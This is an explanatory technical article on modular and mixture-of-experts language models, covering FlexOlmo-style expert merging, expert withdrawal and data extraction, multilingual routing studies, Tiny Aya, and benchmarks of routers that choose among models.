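Jiang and colleagues found a different ranking. They fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each representing one owner's private data. With a 3-billion-parameter starting model, averaging the copies' weights scored 73.6 and FlexOlmo's method scored 72.5. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the scores were 80.5 and 77.5. Branch-Train-Merge also did better than FlexOlmo's method at both sizes.

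This is probably because the three tasks were similar and the fine-tuning was light, so the copies stayed close together. When Jiang and colleagues gave the owners quite different image-recognition tasks (pets, flowers and satellite pictures), averaging scored 74.2 and FlexOlmo's method scored 92.9. Morrison and colleagues averaged the weights of language models that had trained at length on different subjects. The resulting model was nearly useless, scoring 6.5, whereas the model they all came from had scored 31.3.

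Developers whose specialist models differ only slightly can therefore try averaging the weights first. Averaging takes almost no compute, and the merged model is no larger than one specialist.

*MetaMoE*, Jiang and colleagues' own method, scored highest of the methods that kept the data private, with 74.4 and 81.6. It changes FlexOlmo's recipe in three ways. It picks public texts that resemble the private data but differ from one another, includes them in each expert's training, and has the gate use the whole passage as well as the current token. After joining the experts, it also trains them further as a group on the public texts, which makes it harder to remove one later.

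### The joined model is no longer small

Each of FlexOlmo's parts comes from a small model with 7 billion parameters. The joined model has 37 billion parameters, and about 20 billion are active at once because four of its eight experts process each token. As in Mixtral, the experts share attention blocks, so the total is less than eight times 7 billion, and each new owner adds about 4.3 billion parameters. The joined model takes 74 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and 18.5 gigabytes at half a byte, which is still more than a phone's entire memory. FlexOlmo lets separate owners build a medium-sized model, but a device that can run one owner's model may not be able to run the joined one.

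Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, asked whether the experts need to be so large. An owner's expert starts as a copy of the public one, so only the difference between the two needs to be stored. For each table of weights, the researchers approximate that difference by the product of two thin tables. The width of the thin tables is called the rank, and a lower rank gives a smaller, rougher approximation. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-64 approximation needs only 3% as many numbers.

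They applied this to Ai2's six publicly available experts, choosing a separate rank for each. The mixture shrank from 33.3 billion parameters to 10.75 billion. With four experts active, its average score on six groups of general tests rose from 45.5 to 47.2. At half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 5.4 gigabytes.

The improvement from compression suggests that the full-sized experts were doing some harm on those tests. Another of Pirchert and colleagues' results also suggests this, since the public model with only the mathematics expert scored 47.8, higher than the full mixture of seven experts. Shi and colleagues tested each specialist without the public expert, so their tables do not include that comparison. Specialists look weaker when tested alone because training on one subject made them forget others. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, the news specialist scored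 46.5, compared with 68.7 for the public model.

The re-test also has limits. Pirchert and colleagues chose the ranks by looking at one of the six groups of tests, which slightly favours their mixture. None of the six measures news writing, poetry or programming, the skills an operator would add those experts for. The best rank for the news expert was 1, which removes 99.96% of its parameters, but general tests cannot show whether it still helps with news. Unlike the others, the mathematics expert did slightly worse than its full-sized version even at rank 2,048, the highest that still saves parameters. Experts generally needed higher ranks for tests of reasoning than for tests of knowledge.

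### Withdrawing an expert

The operator can withdraw an owner's contribution without retraining by deleting the expert and its gate row from every layer. The operator can also switch an expert off for only some users, for example where a licence forbids commercial use. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores for news writing fell and those for other tasks hardly changed. Ai2 (2025) quoted its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time".

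Shi and colleagues go further and describe removal of the data's influence as guaranteed, because an owner's data changed only that owner's expert and row. Deleting both leaves the same numbers the mixture would have had if the owner had never joined, so earlier methods of removing data from a trained network aren't needed.

The argument holds only if nothing else in the model depends on the data. The optional gate training breaks this condition because it adjusts all the experts' rows together, partly on public texts chosen to resemble the departing owner's, and the remaining rows keep those adjustments after the owner leaves. To remove that owner's influence completely, an operator must either restore the untuned rows or repeat the tuning without that owner. Restoring the untuned rows loses little performance, since gate training added only 1.1 points in the larger comparison.

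The documents may also exist elsewhere. Ai2 took both its public text and its news collection from the same web crawl and used a classifier to separate them. Any article the classifier missed would have stayed in the public model's training data, so deleting the news expert would not remove its influence. Hospitals that treated the same patient might have the same problem with each other's records. Anyone who downloaded the expert before its owner withdrew it still has a copy.

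Shi and colleagues' main extraction experiment measured how much private text a user could recover while the expert was still in place. It did not test whether traces remain after the expert is removed, though such a test is possible. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it continue each one ten times. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

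| Model | Share of documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The 0.1% extracted from the public model probably consists of texts with predictable continuations. FlexOlmo's 0.7% is about 70 documents in 10,000, which might be acceptable for textbooks but not for medical records. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single document. They do not give an extraction rate for the mixture after the mathematics expert is removed. Testing for near-verbatim copying also misses facts that a model reveals in different words.

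The gate row starts as the average of the private documents' embeddings, so it exposes a summary of them, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Their method also averages in some public texts, and they argue that an outsider who doesn't know the number of private documents cannot recover the private average. This gives very little protection to an owner with many documents. If an owner mixes 500 public texts with 50,000 private ones, the private average still makes up 99% of the row.

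### The owners were simulated

Researchers at Ai2 assembled the seven datasets for FlexOlmo's experiments, mostly from public sources, and designed them not to overlap. They also trained all the experts themselves, using one recipe and the same number of tokens. No hospital or newspaper took part. The experiments therefore show that experts can work together when one competent team prepares them all, but not how well the method works when data owners have little data, clean it badly or hold much the same documents as other owners. An owner might also supply an expert with weak safety training, or a deliberately harmful one.

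Real data owners would need considerable computing power and text. At the speed Ai2 trained the public model, training on 50 billion tokens takes about 1,800 processor-hours, or ten days on eight high-end graphics processors. Many hospitals have neither the processors nor that much text.

According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), Danish Foundation Models, an outside project that develops open models for Danish, has since based its own architecture on FlexOlmo. This shows interest from outside Ai2, but settling whether the method works between real data owners would require scores from experts that independent institutions had trained on their own private data.

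### Joining models after instruction and safety training

FlexOlmo's experts were trained to predict text, which is only the first stage of making an assistant. Developers usually follow it with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, and often with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Morrison and colleagues, who include several of FlexOlmo's creators, tried to combine experts after these later stages, using a method they call BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route).

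The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions and trained four experts for it. The mathematics and code experts went through all the training stages, while the tool-use and safety experts had only supervised fine-tuning. As in FlexOlmo, each new expert was trained alongside a frozen expert that preserved the original model's abilities.

Freezing everything else no longer worked. Tool use requires new special tokens, for example to mark a call to another program, and a model cannot learn these if the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with those layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. Reinforcement learning in mathematics made no progress until Morrison and colleagues unfroze the attention blocks too. Each expert therefore had its own version of the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues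 averaged these versions, as in Branch-Train-MiX, and then trained only the gate, on 5% of the fine-tuning examples from all the subjects.

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| BAR, five experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 93.9 |
| One model, later stages repeated on all subjects | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 92.8 |
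| One model, specialised text training repeated too | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 43.2 | 90.4 |

The overall score averages seven categories, including three that the table omits. BAR scored nearly as well as a single model after full retraining, but that model would be much smaller and take less compute to run. BAR also lost about ten points in chat compared with the original model, more than either retrained model did.

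The practical advantage of combining separately trained experts is that developers can replace one of them. When Morrison and colleagues swapped an older code expert for a better one and retrained the gate, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category fell by more than half a point. They would have had to retrain a conventional model on every subject to update it in the same way.

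BAR needs nearly all its experts for every token. Its overall score was 48.2 with four of the five active, but 38.8 with two. Removing an expert's influence is also harder than in FlexOlmo, because each subject's data has affected the shared layers, which are averaged across experts. Deleting the expert alone would leave part of its influence in those layers. An operator who had kept every expert's version of the layers could recompute the average without the deleted expert's version and retrain the gate. Training the gate also requires pooling examples from every subject, so in practice, data owners would have to share some of their data.

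### SmallTalk LM keeps whole models apart

The members can stay separate if the aim is to run on modest hardware. In *No Need to Talk* (2024), Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL describe SmallTalk LM, a set of complete small models from which a router picks one for each text. The router consists of one tiny language model per member, each with 4.4 million parameters. Each tiny model computes the probability of the text's opening, and the member whose tiny model gives the highest value processes the whole text.

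Training divides the data without any subject labels.

1. Assign a batch of texts to the tiny models at random, and train each on its share.
2. Take a new batch and assign each text to the tiny model that gives its opening the highest probability, while keeping the shares equal in size.
3. Train the tiny models on their new shares, and repeat until each has come to favour a different kind of text.
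4. Use the finished router to divide the full training data, and train each member on its own part.

The experts do not need to exchange data during training, so they can be trained on machines with slow connections. Filippova and colleagues compared sets of 4 to 32 experts with a single model of one expert's size, trained on the same total number of tokens. With 1.3-billion-parameter experts, perplexity was up to 18% lower than the single model's, and running the set took less than 3% more computation. On other tasks, the sets were at least as accurate as the single model in 75% of cases. A set of 32 experts with 335 million parameters each had a perplexity of 9.07, about the same as the 9.11 of a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, and took a third of the computation to run.

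The 32 larger members have about 42 billion parameters in total, more than FlexOlmo. But each text uses only one of them, so a laptop could keep the rest on disk. FlexOlmo may use different experts for the next token, so it has to keep all of them in memory.

In the main experiments, the router chose an expert based on the first 256 tokens of a text, and the set of experts still beat the single model when the router used only 32. But the router chooses only once, so a text that begins as a legal question and turns into a programming task stays with the expert that suited its opening. The experts also don't correspond to owners, because the training procedure grouped the texts and needed access to the whole collection.

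## Experiments with many languages

SmallTalk LM groups its training texts without labels, but developers can also divide text by language. The choice matters most for small models, because the languages must share a limited number of parameters. Adding a language can lower a small model's scores in the languages it already handled, an effect researchers call the *curse of multilinguality*.

Training a separate model for each language ends the competition between languages, but it also prevents a model from using in one language what it learned from another. A model that learned arithmetic mostly from English text can often solve similar problems in Swahili, while a model trained only on Swahili would have far fewer worked problems to learn from.

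### Three ways to divide the work

One answer is to train a single mixture of experts on every language and let the gate divide the work among the experts. LOLA, released in 2024, was trained this way on more than 160 languages. Its developers found that the gate's choices partly followed language families, although nobody had labelled them.

Developers can instead assign experts to languages themselves. In 2024 Blevins and colleagues applied Branch-Train-Merge to groups of languages and called the result cross-lingual expert language models. With the same amount of training computation, their experts outperformed a jointly trained model in every language they considered, and they could add an expert for a new language without damaging the others. The difficulty is choosing which expert to use. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (Khandelwal,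 Mosbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 medical model that has experts for whole language families and works only if the language of the query is identified first.

The third answer is to release several complete models, each tuned for one region. Cohere did this with its Tiny Aya models. The user or a router chooses one, and each model has to fit on the device by itself.

### Where gates separate languages

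Most of the evidence on how mixtures handle languages comes from recording which experts the gate picks. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, did this for four open models, using the same passages in English and twelve other languages. For each passage and layer, they averaged the gate's weights over all tokens to get each expert's share of the work. They then measured how far these shares differed from those for the English version.

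The difference was large in the early layers, small in the middle and large again in the late layers. In the middle layers, a passage used much the same experts whatever its language. This may be because the early layers convert the words of a particular language into a more general form and the late layers convert the result back. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern among English, Chinese and Arabic.

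This pattern had exceptions. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer for every language, for reasons Bandarkar and colleagues could not explain. OLMoE, a small mixture trained almost entirely on English, showed the pattern clearly only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese. None of the four models could handle Bambara, a West African language, and all four routed it very differently from English in every layer.

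The closer a language's middle-layer routing was to that of English, the better the model did on Belebele, a reading test available in many languages. In OLMoE, the correlation between distance from English and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in every middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. The routing may not cause the difference in accuracy, since more training text in a language could both bring its routing closer to that of English and raise accuracy.

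### Pushing the gate towards English routes

To test for a causal effect, Bandarkar and colleagues changed the gate's scores while the models answered questions. They worked in three steps.

1. Run English mathematics problems through the model and record the share of tokens for which the gate picks each expert.
2. Subtract the same expert's share on general text. Keep the experts whose share rises by more than a set threshold, often 30 percentage points.
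3. When the model answers a mathematics question in another language, raise the scores of those experts in the middle layers.

The mild version of the third step raises an expert's score by half a standard deviation of the layer's scores, h′ = h + 0.5s. In the earlier example of a gate with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, half a standard deviation is about 0.6. The third expert's score would rise from 0 to 0.6, still below the second expert's 1, so the gate would not pick it. The mild version therefore brings in an expert only if it was already close to being chosen. The strong version raises the expert's score above all the others, so the gate always picks it.

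The table gives average scores, in per cent, over ten languages other than English for mathematics and thirteen for medicine.

| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9 | 71.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |

All six averages rose, but results for individual languages varied a good deal. In mathematics, GPT-OSS gained 9.6 points in Swahili, while Qwen3 lost 4.4 in Thai. Each language had only 250 mathematics problems, so Qwen3's loss in Thai was 11 problems. Bandarkar and colleagues had to choose the threshold and the strength of the push separately for each model. The location of the push mattered more than either setting, as the same push just outside the middle layers lowered scores.

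The method raised scores much less in a later test. In *RA-MoE*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to three other mixtures on mathematics, logic and general knowledge in six languages. The average scores rose from 26.9 to 27.1, from 42.3 to 42.4 and from 46.1 to 46.4. Deng and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their own and may have tuned it less thoroughly. Their models were also weaker. Even so, a developer can't count on gaining one or two points by changing the gate's scores alone.

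### Training the gate to share experts

Deng and colleagues gained more by changing the routing during fine-tuning. They first gave a model the same problems in English and in a target language, such as Bengali, and noted those it solved only in English. In each middle layer, they identified up to eight experts that the gate favoured when the model solved the English problems. They then fine-tuned the model on the target-language problems in the usual way, but added a penalty whenever the gate's use of those experts differed from its use in English.

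The penalty treats the gate's weights as a probability distribution, with the weights of all experts outside the chosen group summed into one entry. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the English distribution and q the Bengali one, and it is zero when the two match. Suppose two chosen experts receive weights of 0.20 and 0.10 in English, leaving 0.70 for the rest, and 0.10 and 0.05 in Bengali, leaving 0.85. The penalty is then 0.20 ln 2 + 0.10 ln 2 + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ 0.07.

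This method scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 combinations of model, task and language and tied in the other. The average gain was 2.4 points. The penalty again worked best in the middle layers. For one model on Bengali mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning scored 29.5, applying the penalty in every layer scored 30.2, and applying it only in the middle layers scored 32.9.

Better routing did not help in a language that the model barely knew. OLMoE solved 1.9% of the Bengali mathematics problems before fine-tuning and 2.2% after either kind of fine-tuning.

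The results also suggest why sharing helps. In one model, Deng and colleagues compared the groups of experts used for mathematics in English, Chinese and Spanish. On average, two languages' groups shared 46% of their combined members. In English, the overlap between the groups for mathematics and general knowledge was only 5%. Bandarkar and colleagues likewise found that, at a threshold of 30 points, no expert specialised both in a subject and in languages other than English. A system with a separate mathematics expert for every language would therefore duplicate work that these models can share.

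### When a language uses too few experts

The late layers have a different problem. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026) studied Hebrew in two mixtures, Qwen3-30B-A3B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. Both have about 30 billion parameters, well above the usual limit for a small model, although each token uses only 3 to 4 billion. They found what they call *routing collapse* in the last layers, where Hebrew tokens went mostly to a few experts while English tokens stayed spread out.

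They measured the spread by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*. Four equally used experts give 2 bits. If one of them gets 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, equivalent to about 2.6 equally used experts. With 128 experts the maximum is 7 bits. Qwen3's entropy stayed between 5.0 and 5.5 bits through most of its layers, equivalent to 32 to 45 equally used experts, then dropped sharply for Hebrew at the end.

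The likely cause is a shortage of Hebrew training text. Qwen3 showed a similar drop for Japanese, which is unrelated to Hebrew and uses different scripts. Japanese isn't usually considered a low-resource language, but the training text also contains much less of it than of English.

To repair the collapse, Bar Joseph and colleagues continued the models' original training on text that was 60% Hebrew and 40% English. For Japanese, they examined a version of Qwen3 that another team had trained further on Japanese text. They counted an expert as shared with English if the index (a − b)/(a + b) was between −0.1 and 0.1, where *a* is the expert's average weight in the other language and *b* its weight in English. An expert with a weight of 1.2% in Hebrew and 0.9% in English has an index of 0.14, so it counts as a Hebrew expert.

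| Model and language | Shared experts before | Shared experts after | Test average before | Test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Hebrew | 56 of 128 | 87 of 128 | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Nemotron, Hebrew | 94 of 128 | 127 of 128 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3, Japanese | 67 of 128 | 85 of 128 | 59.8 | 61.5 |

The counts of shared experts are rough because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged each expert's index over all layers, even though expert 5 in one layer is a different block from expert 5 in the next. If one is used more for Hebrew and the other more for English, the average makes both look shared. Comparing the languages layer by layer is more reliable, and by that measure the average similarity between Hebrew and English in Nemotron rose from 0.82 to 0.96, where 1 means identical use of experts.

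Further training largely removed the collapse in Nemotron and for Japanese, and reduced it for Hebrew in Qwen3. It is harder to show that repairing the collapse improved the scores, since training on more Hebrew text should improve a model's Hebrew however the gate behaves. The gains were uneven. Qwen3 got worse on three of the six Hebrew tests, including Israeli trivia, where its score fell from 61.0 to 58.1 while Nemotron's rose from 58.1 to 72.1.

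Supervised fine-tuning without the longer training takes less compute but gave mixed results as a repair. It removed the collapse in Nemotron but left the last layers of Qwen3 almost unchanged for Japanese. In Hebrew, the fine-tuned Nemotron gained 12 points in mathematics and lost 18 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, so its average rose by only 1.2.

### Adding a language by training a few experts

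Khandelwal and colleagues worked with OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and is closer to what a laptop can run. They continued its training on 35 billion tokens, divided equally among English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. Before this training, all the languages other than English shared one small set of experts in the late layers. During it, the languages spread out over more experts in the early and middle layers, and became more distinct from one another mainly in the last layers. The researchers had expected each language to acquire its own experts throughout the network.

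In the last layers, whether two languages shared experts depended more on how many tokens they had in common than on whether they belonged to the same family. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and had similar routing. English and Dutch belong to the same family but share only about 9%, and their routing differed. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between token overlap and difference in routing was −0.56, while the correlation for family membership had a magnitude of only 0.11. This qualifies LOLA's result, because related languages often share a script and many word fragments, so a gate that routes by token can appear to route by language family.

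The researchers used these patterns to add languages with little compute. To add Marathi, for example, they found the experts in the last two layers that the model used much more for Hindi than for any other training language, usually five to seven per layer. They trained those experts and five widely used ones in each of the two layers on 300 million tokens of Marathi, and froze nearly everything else. They repeated this for five other languages, each paired with one the model had already learned.

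| What they trained | Average grammar score, six languages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.9 |
| Random experts | 73.8 |
| Experts of the paired language | 78.7 |
| Those and the widely used experts | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| The whole model | 89.7 |

The fourth method changed less than 2% of the parameters and took about a tenth of the processor time of full training. It improved grammar, measured by whether the model prefers a correct sentence to a faulty one, much more than comprehension. On Belebele, a comprehension test where guessing scores 25%, it raised the average only from 29.1% to 30.6%, and even full training reached just 32.3%. None of these versions would be much use for answering questions in the new languages. The method also needs a related language to start from, so it may not be usable for a language with no close relatives.

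### Tiny Aya and its regional models

In March 2026, Cohere described Tiny Aya, a family of models with 3.35 billion parameters that covers 70 languages. Cohere trained one base model on all the languages, then made a global version and three regional versions from it. Together, the regional models target languages of Africa, South Asia, West Asia, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Because they share a base, each can keep some of what it learned from other regions' languages.

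At half a byte per parameter, each model takes about 1.7 gigabytes, so it can fit on many phones. A user who works mainly in one region's languages could download just that region's model and wouldn't need a router. Someone who regularly writes in both Hindi and French might do better with the global version.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya, which covers 70 languages, strongly favoured the languages with the most resources and did poorly on low- and mid-resource ones. The test included very small languages, such as Borôro, spoken in Brazil, so part of the weakness may come from languages that Cohere never set out to cover.

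Cohere also tested safety with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, and reports a mean safe response rate of 91.1%. The rate in any particular language could be much lower. If nine languages had rates of 95% and the tenth had 56%, the mean would still be 91.1%. Anyone deploying the model needs the lowest rate across languages and the rate for each language they intend to serve. MultiJail also leaves most of the 70 languages untested.

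### How often language identification must be right

Separate specialists help only if queries reach the right one. Suppose that a specialist answers 80% of questions correctly in its own language and 30% in a language it was not tuned for, and that one general model answers 74% correctly in every language. These figures are invented. If the system identifies the language correctly with probability *p*, the specialists' combined accuracy is

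80p + 30(1 − p) = 30 + 50p.

The specialists' expected accuracy exceeds the general model's 74 only if *p* is above 0.88. At 95% they score 77.5, which is 3.5 points higher than the general model, and at 80% they score 70, which is four points lower. Compared with using the general model, a wrong choice lowers expected accuracy by 44 points and a right one raises it by six, so the system needs more than seven right choices to make up for each wrong one.

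The required rate falls if specialists work reasonably well outside their own languages. If they scored 60% on a wrong language instead of 30%, the combined accuracy would be 60 + 20p, and identification would need to be right only 70% of the time. This favours specialists that share a multilingual base, as Tiny Aya's do.

A system can also use the general model when the identifier is unsure. Suppose the identifier is confident about 80% of queries and right on 97% of those. The specialists then score 78.5 on that 80%. If the general model scores its usual 74 on the other 20%, the whole system scores 77.6. The system does need enough memory for one more model.

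An average identification rate can hide poor results for one group of users. If the system recognises a dialect only 70% of the time, its speakers get 65% accuracy from the specialists, nine points lower than they would get from the general model. If these speakers are a small part of the traffic, the overall score may still look good.

### Mixed languages and dialects

Language identification assumes that each query is in one language. Many people mix languages in a sentence (*code-switching*) or write a language in a script other than its usual one. A message may combine Arabic grammar, English technical terms and a few Arabic words in Latin letters. A router that sends the whole message to one model has to ignore part of the message when choosing that model.

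With the figures above, if the identifier picks the right specialist for 97% of ordinary queries but only 50% of mixed ones, its overall rate falls below 88% once mixed queries make up more than about 19% of the traffic. Mixed queries could plausibly reach that share in a city where most people speak two languages.

A gate has an advantage here because it chooses experts for each token, so it can switch in the middle of a sentence. In *MixtureKit*, Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025) built a software library for joining existing models into mixtures and tested it on such text, including a combination of Arabic and Latin. They report that a mixture built with Branch-Train-MiX can outperform ordinary single models on several benchmarks. In their version, separate gates serve different parts of each layer. The result is encouraging for mixed text, but a mixture usually has more parameters than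 any of the models it combines, so some of the gain could come from extra capacity rather than from switching experts.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that Arabic in Latin letters and standard Arabic had similar routing even in the middle layers, which suggests that a mixture can use some of the same experts for different scripts. Khandelwal and colleagues' results suggest that a change of script could matter more in the last layers, because it changes the tokens. Neither group tested sentences that switch language partway through. Bar Joseph and colleagues ran Hebrew and English passages separately, so their results don't show how a gate behaves where the two languages meet.

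### The missing test of whole-model routers

No published study appears to have tested a router that picks among whole models in low-resource languages and measured both accuracy and safety. Studies of gates cannot substitute for such a study. A gate's experts share attention blocks, and a poor choice in one layer affects only part of the calculation, whereas if a router picks the wrong model, that model produces the entire answer.

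A useful test would compare the router with the best single multilingual model in each language, using short messages, dialects and text that mixes languages as well as clean paragraphs. It would also need harmful requests in every language, since the router could mistakenly send one to a model that refuses less reliably. Translated benchmarks alone would not be enough, because people rarely type such polished sentences on a phone.

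## Benchmark tests of routers that pick one model per query

A router that picks one model per query has to choose before any model has answered, usually from the text of the query alone. Researchers mostly test such routers on stored answers. They put the same questions to every model in a pool, grade and save the answers, and can then look up the score that any router would have got. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 405,000 such results. Anyone can use a collection like this to compare a new router with older ones without running the models again.

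### How developers build a router

The simplest routers follow keyword rules, such as sending every query containing "equation" to a mathematics model. These rules are easy to read and correct, but one that sends queries containing "Python" to a code model will also send it questions about snakes.

The routers in research papers mostly learn from graded answers.

1. Collect training queries, have every member answer each one, and record which answers are right.
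2. Use an embedder to turn each query into a list of numbers.
3. Train a small classifier that takes this list and estimates each member's chance of answering correctly.
4. For a new query, compute the estimates and pick the member with the highest.

A *nearest-neighbour* router skips the third step. It finds the training queries most similar to the new one and compares how well each model answered them. If the mathematics model answered eight of the ten closest queries correctly and the general model six, the router picks the mathematics model. A related method sorts the training queries into clusters in advance and records which model does best in each.

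RouteLLM (2024) learns from human preferences between a strong model's answers and a weak model's. Preferences are useful for letters and summaries, which have no single right answer to grade against.

A language model can also choose the member, given the query and a written description of each one. Adding a member then takes only another description, but every query needs an extra model call. The choice may also be poor. In the smaller FlexOlmo comparison, this kind of router did worse than the mathematics specialist alone.

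### Setting the threshold

A router that chooses between a cheap model and a strong one can estimate the chance that the strong model would give the better answer. It sends the query to the strong model if that chance exceeds a threshold, τ.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per query, the strong model costs 10, and the strong model never does worse. Out of 1,000 queries, the router estimates that the strong model has a 5% chance of giving a better answer on 500, a 20% chance on 300 and a 60% chance on 200. If these estimates are accurate, the threshold has the following effect.

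| Threshold τ | Queries sent to the strong model | Average cost per query | Better answers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 205 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 5.5 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2.8 | 120 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A query costs 9 more on the strong model than on the cheap one. Each better answer therefore costs 9/0.6 = 15 in the most promising group, 45 in the middle one and 180 in the last. An operator who values a better answer at 50 should set τ to 9/50 = 0.18.

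*The Routing Plateau* uses a formula that also works for larger pools. The router picks the model with the highest value of U = (1 − λ)p − λc, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of being right, *c* is its scaled cost and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on cost. For two models, this means choosing the strong one if

p_strong − p_cheap > λ(c_strong − c_cheap)/(1 − λ).

When the cheap model has a scaled cost of 0.1, the strong model has a scaled cost of 1, and λ = 0.2, the router picks the strong model only if it is at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to be right. With λ = 0.5 the required difference is 90 points, so the router almost always picks the cheap model.

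### What a cascade costs

A cascade decides whether to use a larger model only after the cheap model has drafted an answer. FrugalGPT (2023) is an early example that tries small models before large ones.

At the same prices of 1 and 10, suppose 30% of queries need the strong model and both systems identify them perfectly. The average costs per query are then:

- router: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7;
- cascade: 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.0.

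The cascade costs 0.3 more because it discards the draft on 30% of queries. But the draft makes it easier to tell which queries are hard. If a router had to send 40% of queries to the strong model to catch the 30% that need it, its average cost would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6. The cascade is cheaper whenever the router has to send more than a third of queries to the strong model.

These figures leave out the cost of running the router and of checking the draft. If the cascade measures self-consistency by having the cheap model answer three times, its average cost rises from 4.0 to 6.0. A cascade also saves less when the two models' prices are closer. At prices of 1 and 2, it costs more than always using the strong model once it sends more than half the queries to that model. Users with hard questions wait for both models, and if a wrong draft looks convincing, the cascade returns it without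 calling the strong model.

### Systems that call several models

Some newer systems call more than one model per query. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model as a router, with one version based on Qwen2.5 and another on Llama 3.2. The router reasons about the question, sends a sub-question to a model it selects, and uses the reply to continue reasoning. It can make up to four such calls before writing the final answer itself, so the co-failure ceiling does not limit it.

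Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = R_format + (1 − α)R_outcome + αR_cost.

The format term is 0 for correctly formatted output. Otherwise it is −1, and the other two terms are set to zero. The outcome term is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The cost term lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the router calls smaller models and gets shorter replies. With α = 0.2, a correct answer with a cost term of 0.4 scores 0.8 + 0.08 = 0.88, and one with a cost term of 0.9 scores 0.98. A wrong answer scores at most 0.2.

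The researchers trained Router-R1 on 14,000 questions from two collections and tested it on those two and five others. They report that it outperformed several strong baselines. In the main experiments, however, they set α to 0, so training did not discourage expensive calls, and the accuracy results don't show that the router saves money. Router-R1 is easier to extend than a classifier because developers can add a model by describing it in the prompt, without retraining.

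*Beyond Gemini-3-Pro* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes JiSi, a system that either returns one model's answer or combines several. It uses a bank of questions with every model's graded answers.

1. Find stored questions with similar wording and score each model on them.
2. Have the highest-scoring models answer the new question.
3. Compare these answers and their lengths with the stored ones, keep only the stored questions that still look similar, and score the models again.
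4. Drop every model whose score is below a set fraction of the top score. If one model remains, return its answer. Otherwise, a model with a good record on similar questions combines the remaining answers into a new one.

The third step helps because questions with similar wording can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, it is easy to prove that every large even number is the sum of two odd numbers, but nobody has proved that every large even number is the sum of two primes. The models' answers to these two questions should look quite different.

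JiSi scored an average of 1.15 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time, across nine benchmarks and at 47% of the cost. But it combined ten very large open models, so the result may not hold for small ones. JiSi also has to collect several answers before deciding whether to return just one, so it never gets the full saving of a router that calls a single model.

### LLMRouterBench

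*LLMRouterBench* tests routers on two separate pools of models. The first has 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the benchmark uses 15 sets of questions to measure whether routing among similar-sized models improves accuracy. The second has 13 flagship models with very different prices, and the benchmark uses ten sets of questions to measure both accuracy and cost. The benchmark includes 391,645 graded answers in total, which took about 1,000 GPU hours and $2,772 in fees to produce.

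Routing is worthwhile in this pool of small models because different ones led in mathematics, code and logic. But the leading routers all scored about the same, and a clustering method did as well as those that trained a neural network. The leading routers also came close to the much simpler rule of using the most accurate model for each set of questions, which suggests that they mainly learned to recognise the subject. Replacing the embedder with a much weaker one made little difference.

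The routers did badly on questions that few models could answer. On 410 questions (11.9% of the test set), at most three models were right. Two of the leading routers picked a model with the right answer on only 24.6% and 23.2% of these questions.

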